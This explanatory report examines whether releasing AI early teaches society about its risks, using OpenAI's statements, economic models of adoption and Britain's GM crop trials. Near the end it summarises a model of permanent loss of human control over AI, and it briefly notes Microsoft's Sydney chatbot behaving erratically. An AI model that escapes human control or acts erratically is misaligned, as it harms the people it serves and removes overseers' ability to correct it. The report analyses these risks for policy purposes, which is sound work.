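# Does releasing a technology early teach society about its risks?

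## The claim that early release teaches society, and how it can be tested

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing steadily more capable versions of a technology to the public and using what happens with each version to guide the next. The term is used in the artificial intelligence (AI) industry, especially by OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI defends the practice as a safety measure as well as a way of doing business, arguing that people, companies and governments learn to handle a powerful technology by living with weaker versions of it first.

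People were asking whether early release teaches society about a technology's risks before AI raised the question. American farmers widely planted genetically modified crops soon after the seeds went on sale, while Britain ran field trials and held a national debate before deciding whether its farmers could grow them commercially. Citizens' panels discussed nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, when its products were already on sale. Discussion of synthetic biology, the design of new biological parts and organisms, began before release. Genetically modified mosquitoes were released in stages. The records of these technologies are long enough to check whether anyone noticed a harm and whether anything changed in time.

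### What OpenAI claims

OpenAI first set out the argument at length in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), a few months after ChatGPT appeared. The company used AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems generally smarter than humans. It argued that a gradual transition to AGI gives people and institutions time to see what is happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks themselves, adapt the economy and write regulation. They can also work out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". It added that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so it preferred a "tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration" to planning without such feedback.

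OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) concludes more bluntly that, if progress is continuous, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". In *Our principles* (2026), the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, broadened the idea into what he called resilience. He wrote that society has to contend with each new level of capability, understand it and integrate it, and that much of the protection has to come from outside the laboratory, such as medical countermeasures that work against any pathogen. He added that this was not the company's only safety strategy, and that work on making the systems themselves safe had to continue.

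*Resilience in the age of AI*, written by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba for the company's charitable foundation, makes the historical case for resilience. After fires burned down cities, societies developed fire-resistant materials, hydrants, professional fire departments and building codes. Thomas Edison's Pearl Street power station lit part of Manhattan in 1882. Electrocutions, fires and public panic followed, and then came insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing bodies and a national electrical code. Zaremba concludes that "No general purpose technology ever made itself safe", which is fair but leaves open who will do the work and when. By his reckoning, resilience took millennia for fire and decades for electricity, but AI allows years. The two examples show that societies can learn from use, but not that they can learn that fast. Both examples also ended well, whereas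 asbestos and leaded petrol stayed on sale for decades after doctors had described the damage they did.

In *Intelligence as a Utility*, an issue of its policy newsletter, OpenAI itself pointed to a case that ended badly. It urged AI developers to build protections before the technology becomes "fully embedded in everyday life", and quoted its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, on the mistakes made with teenagers during the rise of social media. Social media companies released early, updated constantly and had enormous numbers of users to learn from. If the safeguards for teenagers still came too late, early release was not enough to produce them in time. By September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) was asking Congress for mandatory national safety requirements.

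These statements combine three claims that need different evidence. The easiest to support is that the developer learns about its product. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations that Microsoft had evidently not expected users to hold, and confidence in its tests would not have revealed the problem. The second claim is that the public learns how to use the technology, including what to trust it with, when to check it and which tricks to watch for. The third, and the hardest to support, is that institutions such as legislatures, regulators, courts, schools and hospitals change their rules. OpenAI makes this claim too. Its *Keeping America out in front on AI* calls democratic decision-making central to resilience, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that policy develop in repeated steps, with agreed safeguards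 now and stronger rules as experience accumulates.

The claim about institutions matters most. A developer may find a fault expensive to fix, and a skilled user can do little for a bystander hurt by someone else's use. In both situations, protection depends on a rule. Crops, nanotechnology and mosquitoes are relevant mainly to this claim. The way regulators and the public responded to them may carry over to chatbots, but what a seed company learned about its own seeds is little help in predicting what a society will learn from chatbots.

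### Gradual progress and small early harms

The claim assumes that AI will advance in steps, an assumption OpenAI states openly. The company once expected AGI to arrive suddenly, in which case society would learn little about the strong system from practice on weak ones. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, with society learning something from each about the next.

Even if capability grows smoothly, early harms also have to be small enough to survive and undo, and similar enough to later harms for the lessons to transfer. Learning to spot essays written by a chatbot, for example, teaches a school nothing about engineered pathogens. Society also has to respond before the next version makes its response obsolete. OpenAI concedes part of this, calling insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future systems.

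Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says in Beatrice Nolan's *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (2025) that iterative deployment works best when releases are very frequent and each changes little. Trager doubted that OpenAI's releases fit that description, because some new systems could differ greatly from anything the company had deployed before. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, accepts in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025) that releasing models was helpful on balance at the time of writing, but counts several past models as jumps rather than small changes. Mowshowitz expects the worst jumps to come when safety methods stop working just as failures become more dangerous, and argues that people who wait for visible effects before responding to exponential growth respond too late. Mowshowitz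 would therefore keep iterative deployment only if the developer also uses it to find out when to stop.

The dispute is about the burden of proof as well as how progress unfolds. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, read the 2025 statement as requiring overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone acts, with release as the default until then. This standard could distort what developers learn, because a developer who relaxes after each uneventful release may be mistaking luck for evidence of safety.

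Learning by release also requires something to go wrong. Altman has explicitly accepted this, saying that AI's benefits justify some harm, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (2026). David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 model launches at OpenAI and resigned in 2026, thinks the harm has become too great to accept. He argues in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) that trial and error makes failures inevitable, and that the stakes of those failures grow as systems become more capable. He wants safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. A company spokesperson replied, in Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), that OpenAI does hold models back or pause training when it needs to slow down.

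The reply is consistent with what the company had written before. In 2023 OpenAI said that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefit and harm shifted, and in 2025 it listed alternatives, such as limiting a model to trusted users or releasing only the tools that an AI had developed. In 2026 AI companies withheld some models from the public. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published that November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI's considered position is therefore narrower than its slogans. It holds that early release teaches society only up to some level of danger, but the company has not given outsiders a way to tell when that level has been reached.

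Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, make a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They argue that a technology changes society only as people and organisations build it into their work, and that this process, which they call diffusion, takes decades. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric motors had little visible effect on productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign whole plants to benefit from electricity. Generative AI looked similar in August 2024, when 40 per cent of American adults used it but it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours.

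Slow diffusion gives society time, and Narayanan and Kapoor want society to use it to build resilience, "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". They take the definition from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who list resilience with three other ways of governing a new technology: analysing its risks beforehand, taking precautions beforehand, and making somebody liable afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor think the first two suit AI badly because many of its risks are hard to establish before use. Resilience combines elements of acting before and after harm. People prepare in advance to limit the damage when harm occurs, through early-warning systems, compulsory reporting of adverse events, protection for whistleblowers and defences against risks already identified.

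For OpenAI, the time to learn comes from releasing weak systems before strong ones, while for Narayanan and Kapoor it comes from the caution of the organisations that adopt the technology. They point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how much larger each round of driving could be than the last. Their argument is strongest for hospitals, courts and factories. It is weaker for uses that no organisation has to approve, such as a lonely teenager confiding in a chatbot or a criminal writing malicious code, and by 2026 OpenAI reported more than a billion users.

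### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change when it is new, but nobody yet knows its effects well enough to say what needs changing. By the time the effects are plain, so much of the economy and daily life depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example is the car. A British royal commission in the first decade of the twentieth century thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. People could already see the dust, but by the time they could see the car's other problems, they had built towns around it.

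Early release addresses one half of this dilemma by bringing knowledge of a technology's effects sooner, but it also brings investment and habits sooner. Whether it helps on balance depends on whether that knowledge grows faster than the difficulty of acting on it. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* describes a "flywheel" in which broad access creates scale, scale brings new business, and the revenue pays for more capable models and more access. OpenAI presents this as good news about its finances, but it is also a fair description of how a technology becomes hard to change.

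Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem, so he proposed preferring decisions that people can correct. A decision is easy to correct if its mistakes are quick and cheap to discover, do little damage in the meantime, and take little time or money to fix. That favours small installations over large ones, short lead times over long ones, and several designs over a single standard. It also calls for funded monitoring, because errors that nobody looks for go uncorrected.

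Staged release comes closest to this advice in practice. The developer or a regulator widens access step by step, and decides at each step whether to continue, change or stop. Iterative deployment need not include such decisions. A company can learn a good deal from each version it releases without ever having to justify releasing the next. Nolan noticed that OpenAI's 2025 statement did not mention staged deployment. Mowshowitz thinks a developer can responsibly be far bolder with closed iterative deployment than with open. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, but it cannot recall the copies once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

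### Learning, lock-in, polarization and habituation

In this report, society learns from a harm only if somebody notices it, somebody traces it to its cause, a rule or practice changes because of it, and outcomes then improve.

Society went through most of the steps of learning from a failure after the Flash Crash of 2010. American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, so the failure was obvious. The cause was less clear, and Narayanan and Kapoor write only that automated high-frequency trading probably played a part. Regulators still introduced new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast. The introduction of these curbs does not by itself show that markets became safer.

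Society tends to miss the lessons of early release when failures are hard to recognise in individual cases. Epic, a company that makes software for hospital records, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool performed well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so in testing the tool had been predicting the illness partly from its treatment. Use in hospitals revealed a problem that testing had not, which supports the case for release. But to the people at the bedside, a sepsis case that the software misses looks like any other missed case. The pattern appeared only after somebody compared the tool's predictions with the outcomes of many patients.

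Early release teaches society only if all four steps after the harm succeed. If each step succeeds four times in five, independently of the others, all four succeed in about 41 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The evidence is also much stronger for some steps than for others. A newspaper scandal shows that somebody noticed the harm, and a statute shows that a rule changed, but neither shows that fewer people were harmed afterwards, which the claim requires and which is the hardest step to establish.

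Exposure, meaning that people or institutions encounter a technology in use rather than only hear about it or debate it, can also lead to lock-in or polarization. In lock-in, investment, habit and dependence make a technology hard to change even after its harms are known. Lock-in is visible when an official or a manufacturer accepts that the harm is real but keeps the product in use because replacing it would cost too much. In polarization, exposure or information moves groups with different values further apart. Surveys show this when the gap between such groups widens after both have encountered the same product or read the same facts.

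Habituation is easy to mistake for learning. It occurs when people become less concerned or vigilant because a technology is familiar, without evidence that the risk has fallen. People who have learned that a technology is safe also worry less, so a drop in concern alone is not enough to distinguish the two. The sign of habituation is that people check, complain or report less while the measured rate of harm holds steady or nobody measures it.

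Several of these can happen at once in the same country. Engineers may learn while the public grows used to the risk, and a legislature may split along party lines over a hazard that the industry has already fixed.

### The world nobody sees

Claiming that early release taught society something means comparing what happened with what would have happened if the technology's makers had held it back. We can observe only the first. When no disaster follows a cautious release, the caution may equally well have been unnecessary or have worked, so the lack of a disaster after GPT-2 doesn't show that OpenAI's worry about releasing it in 2019 was misplaced, as Altman now says it was.

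Without the early release, more than the launch date would have been different. Mowshowitz argues that the main effect of ChatGPT's release was to set off a great increase in spending on AI and in its use. If so, the release that was supposed to give institutions time to adapt also shortened the time they had. OpenAI's 2023 statement lists "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible harms of deployment, but doesn't estimate the size of this effect. Society can also learn about a technology before it is released. Researchers can run contained trials, governments can commission technology assessment (organised study of a technology's likely effects), and citizens' juries can deliberate. Early release therefore has to work better than these methods, not just better than no study at all.

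The remaining test is to compare cases that did happen. Two countries may have adopted the same crop at different times and under different rules. Two technologies of the same period may have reached the public, one after debate and the other without it. A single product may have been released all at once in one place and in stages in another. If early release teaches, societies that got a technology first should have noticed its harms sooner, changed their rules sooner and ended up with better outcomes than those that waited, or at least better outcomes than they had before the change. If early release mostly entrenches the technology, they should have noticed the harms sooner but changed their rules less.

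Such comparisons are rough because countries differ in their courts, newspapers and recent scandals, not just in their release dates. The record also omits harms that nobody noticed. Narayanan and Kapoor make this complaint about the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures that shares the biases of the news because its compilers draw on news reports. If few harms are recorded, the technology may be safe, or people may not have been paying attention.

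A country that waits can also read its neighbour's accident reports and copy its rules, and may do well as a result. A simple comparison of early and late adopters would then count against early release, even though the late adopter had learned from it. The people harmed by the early release would not be the ones who benefited from the lesson.

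## When early release pays: two economic models and a worked example

Two economic models lead to nearly opposite conclusions about how quickly a society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, favours gradual adoption. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), by Joshua Gans of the University of Toronto, often favours fast adoption. Both papers were written with generative AI in mind. They disagree mainly about how society learns about harm. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that it learns as time passes, however many people use the technology, while Gans assumes that it learns only through use.

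### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old, safe technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. In a disaster, every sector that cannot stop using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable it has become. Each sector that has switched has a probability η (eta) of being unable to switch back. Their example is secondary education, where schools may be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it becomes clear that pupils are learning less.

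Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it strikes at a random time, so each quiet year makes it a little less likely that one is coming. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, the initial probability is 20 per cent and the average wait is 20 years. By Bayes's rule, the probability falls to about 8 per cent after 20 quiet years and about 3 per cent after 40. A quiet year lowers the probability by the same amount whether every school uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman chose this assumption for simplicity, but they also think it reasonable, because people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

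A sector should then switch once its immediate gain from the new technology exceeds

µ × λ × η × (the lasting loss from being stuck with it),

where µ is the current probability that a disaster is coming and λ (lambda) is the rate at which it would arrive. If η were zero, the whole expression would be zero, and every sector should switch as soon as the new technology was better, because it could always switch back. The entire case for delay therefore rests on irreversibility. With η at one half, and damage of between one and five times a sector's output, the best path takes about 40 years to reach every sector if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth.

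If the technology adds 1.8 points, the best path takes almost 60 years. The better technology should spread more slowly because, in this model, a more capable technology also does more damage, and a short delay sacrifices little compared with a very rich future. The result reverses in sectors where the damage is smaller than what the technology produces. The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the underlying numbers are.

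### Learning by use

Gans calls learning that doesn't require adoption "lab learning". He thinks it works well for medicines and building materials, which behave in use much as they do in tests, but less well for technologies whose effects depend on how people respond to them. A new social media algorithm may seem harmless over a short period but change behaviour once widely deployed. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument, also lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. If nobody can learn about such harms during a pause, the pause only delays both the benefits and the discovery of the harms.

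His model has two periods. In each, an imaginary planner who counts everyone's gains and losses chooses what share x of society gets the technology. Full use brings a benefit b per period. With probability µ the technology is harmful, and full use then also does damage d, which is larger than b. The chance that the planner discovers a real harm by the end of the first period equals the share released, so releasing to half of society reveals it half the time and releasing to nobody never does. The planner multiplies second-period gains and losses by a discount factor δ (delta), which is slightly below 1.

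In the worked example, b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9. A planner who ignores learning expects a net benefit of 1 − 4µ in each period, and so releases the technology only if µ is below 0.25.

Suppose now that µ is 0.3 and that the planner can withdraw the technology after the first period. Full release loses 0.2 on average in that period (1 − 1.2). But the planner then knows the truth. With probability 0.7 the technology is harmless and brings another 1, worth 0.9 when discounted, and otherwise the planner withdraws it and gets nothing. The second period is therefore worth 0.63 in expectation, and the whole plan is worth 0.43. In general, full release is worth

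b − µd + δ(1 − µ)b,

which is positive as long as µ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), or 1.9/4.9, about 0.39. Learning has raised the acceptable probability of harm from 0.25 to 0.39. Half measures don't help in this case. Releasing to half of society at µ = 0.3 halves the first-period loss, but it also leaves half of any harm undiscovered, and the plan is worth only 0.125.

If release cannot be undone, whatever share the planner releases in the first period stays in use in the second. Assuming that the planner goes on to full release after a quiet first period, releasing to a share x is worth

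(x + δ)(b − µd) + δµ(d − b) × x(1 − x).

The final term is the value of learning. It is zero when x is 0, because the planner has learned nothing, and zero again when x is 1, because it is too late to act on the lesson. The best share is

x = [b − µd + δµ(d − b)] / [2δµ(d − b)],

capped at 1. It reaches 1 when µ is b/(d + δ(d − b)), or 1/6.7, so full release is right only up to about 0.15. At µ = 0.2 the best choice is to release to 69 per cent of society, which is worth 0.43, against 0.38 for full release. As µ rises further, the planner also has to check that the best partial release is better than no release at all, which is worth zero. Setting the value of the best partial release to zero and solving for µ gives a limit of about 0.286. The best share is still 41 per cent at that point, so the right policy drops from releasing to two fifths of society to releasing to nobody.

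| Probability of harm (µ) | Learning ignored | Release can be undone | Release cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | everyone | everyone | everyone |
| 0.20 | everyone | everyone | 69% |
| 0.27 | nobody | everyone | 45% |
| 0.30 | nobody | everyone | nobody |
| 0.40 | nobody | nobody | nobody |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, irreversibility can only slow adoption. In Gans's model, it slows an optimistic planner, who would otherwise release to everyone, but a mildly pessimistic planner (µ between 0.25 and 0.286) still releases to some people to learn.

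The January 2024 draft of Gans's paper gets two of these limits wrong. For reversible release, it prints d − δb where the algebra in its proof gives d + δb. With this misprint, full release appears worthwhile up to a probability of 0.61, but at 0.5 it loses 0.55 on average. For irreversible release, the draft puts the upper limit for partial release at 0.33. Gans checked that the planner would want to continue after a quiet first period, but not that starting the release was worthwhile. At µ = 0.3, below that limit, even the best partial release loses about 0.065. The draft's formula for the best share also has a misprint in its numerator. These errors make release look better than it is but don't change the direction of the argument, and the abstract of the version published in *Economic Policy* in 2025 states the same general conclusion.

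### Studies and small tests

Gans compares release with having no way of learning, but a government may also be able to commission a study. Neither paper works out how good a study has to be to beat release, though Gans's numbers are enough to do so. At µ = 0.3, with reversible release that reveals every harm, full release is worth 0.43. Holding the technology back for one period to study it is worth more if the study has a better than 75 per cent chance of finding a real harm. The study can miss some harms and still be the better choice because nobody gets hurt while it is going on. So advocates of early release need to show that use would reveal a good deal that studies would miss.

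A small test may do better than either. João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles model one in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Gans assumes that each extra user adds equally to the chance of discovery, but they assume that the first users add most, as in a clinical trial, where the first thousand patients reveal more than the tenth thousand. Suppose that a test on 1 per cent of society had a 90 per cent chance of revealing a real harm. In Gans's example, with µ at 0.3, testing first and releasing if no harm appeared would be worth about 0.55, compared with 0.43 for releasing to everyone at once. Whether release could be undone would also hardly matter, because the test would commit so few people to the technology.

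Guerreiro and colleagues propose that a regulator either allow immediate release or require a test, then use the test results to decide whether the developer may release the product more widely. They don't expect developers to make these choices well on their own, because developers bear little of the harm to other people and tend to be more optimistic about that harm than everyone else. Their proposal is a form of staged release, and Gans prefers something similar. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he argued for more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to identify harms while it is still possible to limit the damage.

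Some side effects become visible only when enough people have used a product for long enough, and a company can't learn the effects of five years of use by doubling its users every month. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, also economists at MIT, account for both the number of users and the length of use. They recommend a cap on how much a company can scale up in each period, which the regulator raises or holds as evidence comes in. They prove that such a cap gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know how the company learns or how much risk it is willing to impose on others. They don't say where to set the cap or how to enforce it.

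### When nobody notices or nobody acts

In Gans's reversible case, full release always reveals a real harm, and the planner always withdraws a technology known to be harmful. Real societies can fail at either point. The following extension, which is not in Gans's paper, adds a detection probability q, the chance that somebody notices a real harm and traces it to the technology, and a response probability r, the chance that a noticed harm leads to effective correction while correction is still possible. Suppose that a society releases the technology to everyone and keeps using it unless both of these things happen. Without any correction, release is worth (1 + δ)(b − µd). With probability µqr, correction spares society the second period's damage at the cost of its benefit. Full release is therefore worth

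(1 + δ)(b − µd) + δµqr(d − b).

When q and r are both 1, this is the reversible case again, and when either is 0, learning adds nothing. At µ = 0.3 the formula gives −0.38 + 0.81qr, which is positive only if qr exceeds about 0.47. If q and r are equal, each has to be about 0.69. A society that notices nine harms in ten still has to correct more than half of those it notices. The required value of qr also rises steeply with the probability of harm, from 0.11 at µ = 0.26 to 0.80 at µ = 0.35.

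A low response probability (r) weakens the case for release as much as a low detection probability (q), so better monitoring is of little use to a country whose legislature is deadlocked. Releasing more widely can also raise q while lowering r, which is the Collingridge dilemma in numerical form. Gans's irreversible case gives an example in the term x(1 − x), which is at most one quarter. Here x is the chance of noticing the harm, and 1 − x is the share of society not yet committed to the technology.

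Governments and companies can influence r before release. Gans recommends paying for research into alternative designs, because by the time a harm appears, the dominant design may be so far ahead that there is nothing else to switch to. Governments and companies can also reduce the damage, d. Halving d from 4 to 2 raises the limit for release without any learning from 0.25 to 0.5, a bigger increase than perfect learning brings when d is 4. Gans points out that such preparations partly replace learning, since there is less to gain from discovering a harm that does less damage. OpenAI presents resilience and learning from release as parts of one strategy, but this result means that its investment in resilience can justify a release even if nobody learns much from it.

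The extension so far assumes that people know how good their monitoring is. If they overestimate it, a quiet period will reassure them more than it should. Suppose again that µ is 0.3, and that nobody reports any harm in the first period. The revised probability is

µ(1 − q) / [µ(1 − q) + 1 − µ].

A planner who believes that q is 0.9 lowers the probability of harm from 0.3 to 0.04 after one quiet period, and continues. If q is really 0.2, the probability should fall only to 0.26. That is just above the 0.25 at which another period of use stops being worthwhile, so the planner should stop. With monitoring that poor, it would take more than ten quiet periods to lower the probability to 0.04.

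The planner in this example reasons correctly from a wrong belief about q. The planner won't discover the mistake by observing more quiet periods, because weak monitoring and a safe technology both produce few reports. Somebody has to test the monitoring directly to find out what q is, for example by searching a sample of hospital records for cases that doctors failed to report.

### Who is hurt, and who wants to know

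Gans's planner adds up gains and losses across society, so it doesn't matter whether the people who benefit are also the ones who are hurt. Acemoglu and Lensman partly account for this difference by letting companies bear only some of the damage they cause, and find that companies then adopt the technology too fast. Companies may also adopt it in the wrong order, since a use such as disinformation on social media may be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. But Acemoglu and Lensman still measure the public's welfare through a single representative household. Neither model can distinguish a technology that harms everyone a little from one that ruins a few people, although the two may have very different chances of being noticed and corrected.

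A company's share of the damage also affects whether it wants to learn. In the worked example, suppose that a company receives the whole benefit of 1 but bears only a quarter of the damage, and that this quarter is also 1. The company never loses by releasing, however likely the harm is. It also gains nothing from discovering the harm, because stopping would avoid damage of 1 but give up a benefit of 1. The term for the value of learning contains d − b, so it is zero for the company and large for everybody else.

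Nicolás Figueroa, Carla Guadalupi and Jorge Lemus give another reason for companies not to investigate harm in *Regulation and responsible innovation* (2026). In their model, a company can investigate harm before it sells a product, but this uses resources it could have spent on making the product succeed. The regulator can investigate only after the product is on sale, and cannot fine the company without proof of harm. If the expected harm is modest, the regulator leaves unproven products on the market, so a company that proves harm only earns itself a fine, and it doesn't investigate. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans unproven products. A company could then keep its product on the market by establishing exactly how harmful it is, but the fines that would make the regulator act efficiently also take all the profit, so the company doesn't investigate in this case either.

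So the two probabilities in the extended formula are not independent. A regulator that reliably punishes proven harm raises r, but may lower q by giving companies a reason not to look for proof. Figueroa and colleagues conclude that getting companies to investigate sometimes requires rules that allow bans without proof when the expected harm is small, or limit fines when it is large, even though such rules lead the regulator to make worse decisions about individual products. They had in mind products that are hard to modify once sold, and their examples include asbestos, tobacco and social media platforms. A developer that can repair a chatbot overnight loses less by finding a fault, so their argument applies less strongly to it.

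### When the first harm is a catastrophe

Two periods are enough for learning only if society can still use the lesson after the first harm. Suppose a harmful technology did damage of 100 in the first period instead of 4. Full release would then be worthwhile only if the probability of harm were below 1.9 per cent, even with perfect detection and immediate withdrawal. Gans confines his argument to risks that do not threaten human existence. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the disaster is damaging, but the economy survives and many sectors can go back to the old technology.

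In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models permanent loss of human control over AI. He separates the danger of having a capable model in the world, which builds up month by month, from the danger of each advance to a stronger one. Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, so it increases the first danger and leaves the second unchanged. Extra time therefore makes people safer only if safety researchers use it to reduce both. In a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, development at full speed carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. The risk falls to 8 per cent if developers first devote all computing power to safety research, then follow the original path of development while still giving any spare capacity to safety. This holds even if safety research is only just productive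 enough for the plan to work. Customers would lose all the value of AI services in the first two years, and 13 per cent of their total value over five years.

Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so these percentages depend heavily on the forecasters' judgments. But the learning in Li Gan's model comes from research done before the dangerous system exists, so it doesn't require the public to live with that system first.

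## Genetically modified crops in Britain: field trials and a national debate before sale

The British government called its farm trials of genetically modified (GM) crops the largest in the world, and in 2003 it ran official reviews of the science and the economics alongside the national debate. The more a society can learn from such trials, reviews and debates before farmers grow a crop for sale, the weaker the case for early release.

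### Why planting waited

In the mid-1990s, British shops sold a paste made from GM tomatoes with little controversy. According to *Achieving public dialogue*, an Open University course on public involvement in science, concern grew after North American soya beans began arriving with GM and conventional beans mixed together. Shoppers could avoid the tomato paste by buying another brand, but soya goes into so many processed foods that they could no longer easily avoid GM ingredients.

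The soya also came soon after a food scandal. In 1996, after years of assuring people that beef was safe, ministers announced that BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably passed to humans. *The origins of the debate*, a chapter by the official evaluators of the 2003 debate, singles out BSE among the government and corporate failures that shaped the public mood. People who took part in the debate had learned from BSE that a government may not know enough to decide well and may be too close to producers. This earlier exposure had taught them about governments rather than GM food.

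Seed companies wanted to sell British farmers herbicide-tolerant crops, which survive a weedkiller that kills almost every other plant. English Nature, the government's wildlife adviser, feared that these crops would let farmers clear too many weeds from their fields. Weeds feed insects, and birds eat both. Farmers had been using more and stronger weedkillers for decades, and farmland wildlife was already declining.

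In November 1999 the industry agreed not to plant GM crops widely until the government had assessed these effects, according to *GM Farm Trials*, a UK Parliament briefing for MPs. This voluntary British moratorium operated within a wider European one. The European Union (EU) had approved no new GM crops since October 1998, because several member states had made clear they would oppose approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing GM products.

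Despite the moratorium, about 400 farmers in Britain unknowingly sowed some 5,000 hectares in 1999 and 2000 with Canadian oilseed rape that was about 1 per cent GM. Pollen from neighbouring GM crops had probably contaminated the seed, although the seed growers had kept a distance of at least four kilometres. The government responded by reviewing how far apart GM and conventional crops should be.

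### The Farm Scale Evaluations

The trials, called the Farm Scale Evaluations, tested whether growing a herbicide-tolerant GM crop with its accompanying weedkiller left more or less wildlife in a field than growing the same crop conventionally. They did not test whether GM food was safe to eat. Firbank, Heard and colleagues (2003) noted in *An introduction to the Farm‐Scale Evaluations of genetically modified herbicide‐tolerant crops* that several of the crops had already met most of the regulatory requirements for sale.

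Researchers split each field in two. The farmer grew the GM crop in one half, following the industry's guidelines, and a conventional variety in the other, managed as usual. Both halves had the same weather and similar soil and history, so a difference that recurred across many fields probably came from the crop and its weedkiller.

Farmland varies so much that a few fields would have proved little. Squire, one of the scientists, says in *Some personal remarks on the Farm Scale Evaluations of GMHT crops* that the team calculated it would need 60 to 75 sites per crop to detect an effect. *Automated Discovery of Food Webs from Ecological Data Using Logic-Based Machine Learning*, a later study that reused the data, gives the final selection as 68 fields of maize, 67 of spring oilseed rape, 66 of beet and 65 of winter oilseed rape, 266 in all.

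The researchers collected soil before sowing and after harvest and kept it in greenhouse trays for 18 weeks to see which weeds came up. They caught falling weed seeds in traps throughout the season. *Ecological plasticity governs ecosystem services in multilayer networks* (Gray, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes pitfall traps for beetles at 2, 8 and 32 metres from the field's edge, and baited shelters for slugs and snails. The researchers also counted bees, butterflies, spiders and caterpillars.

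The results for the three spring-sown crops came out in October 2003. GM beet and GM spring rape were worse than the conventional crops for many groups of wildlife, with fewer weeds, weed seeds and insects. GM maize was better for many groups. The winter rape results followed in 2005, after the government had made its decision. The GM winter rape had fewer broad-leaved weeds, bees and butterflies than the conventional crop.

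Squire attributes the difference to when farmers sprayed. Farmers growing conventional beet or rape sprayed mostly around sowing time, which killed the first weeds but let later ones grow under the crop and drop seed. With a tolerant crop, they could spray later, over the growing plants, and kill the late weeds too. In conventional maize, the usual weedkillers, triazines, were so effective that the GM system left more weeds alive.

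So the harm came from how farmers controlled weeds, and genetic modification mattered because it made a new method of weed control possible. The choice of crop also mattered more than the choice between GM and conventional. The environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, told the Commons that the trial crop with the best results for the environment and the one with the worst were both conventional. She added that the government had "nothing like the influence" over conventional crops that it had over GM ones (Hansard, 2004).

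Greenpeace organised the destruction of trial crops in 1999, and protesters later damaged other sites, although Squire says that the team lost very little data. GeneWatch, a campaign group, complained that nobody was counting earthworms or soil microbes. A more serious weakness was that each field was tested for only one growing season. A farmer who grew tolerant crops for two or three years in every four might deplete the weed seeds in the soil much further. A single season also could not show whether weeds would evolve resistance to the new weedkillers, and MPs were already citing reports of such resistance from North America.

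Even so, the trials produced evidence that commercial planting elsewhere had not. Squire writes that nobody had done a large-scale ecological study of harm and benefit in the countries that already grew these crops, including the United States. Years of use had produced little evidence because nobody had set up the comparison. In the terms of the worked example above, the detection probability depended on somebody measuring, and wide planting did not ensure that anybody would.

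### The maize and the banned weedkiller

The favourable result for GM maize had a weakness, because the trials had mostly compared it with a form of farming that was about to become illegal. Most of the conventional maize had been treated with atrazine, a triazine herbicide that the EU was about to withdraw. According to John Whittingdale, the Conservative spokesman, English Nature had said that atrazine turns a maize field into a wildlife desert.

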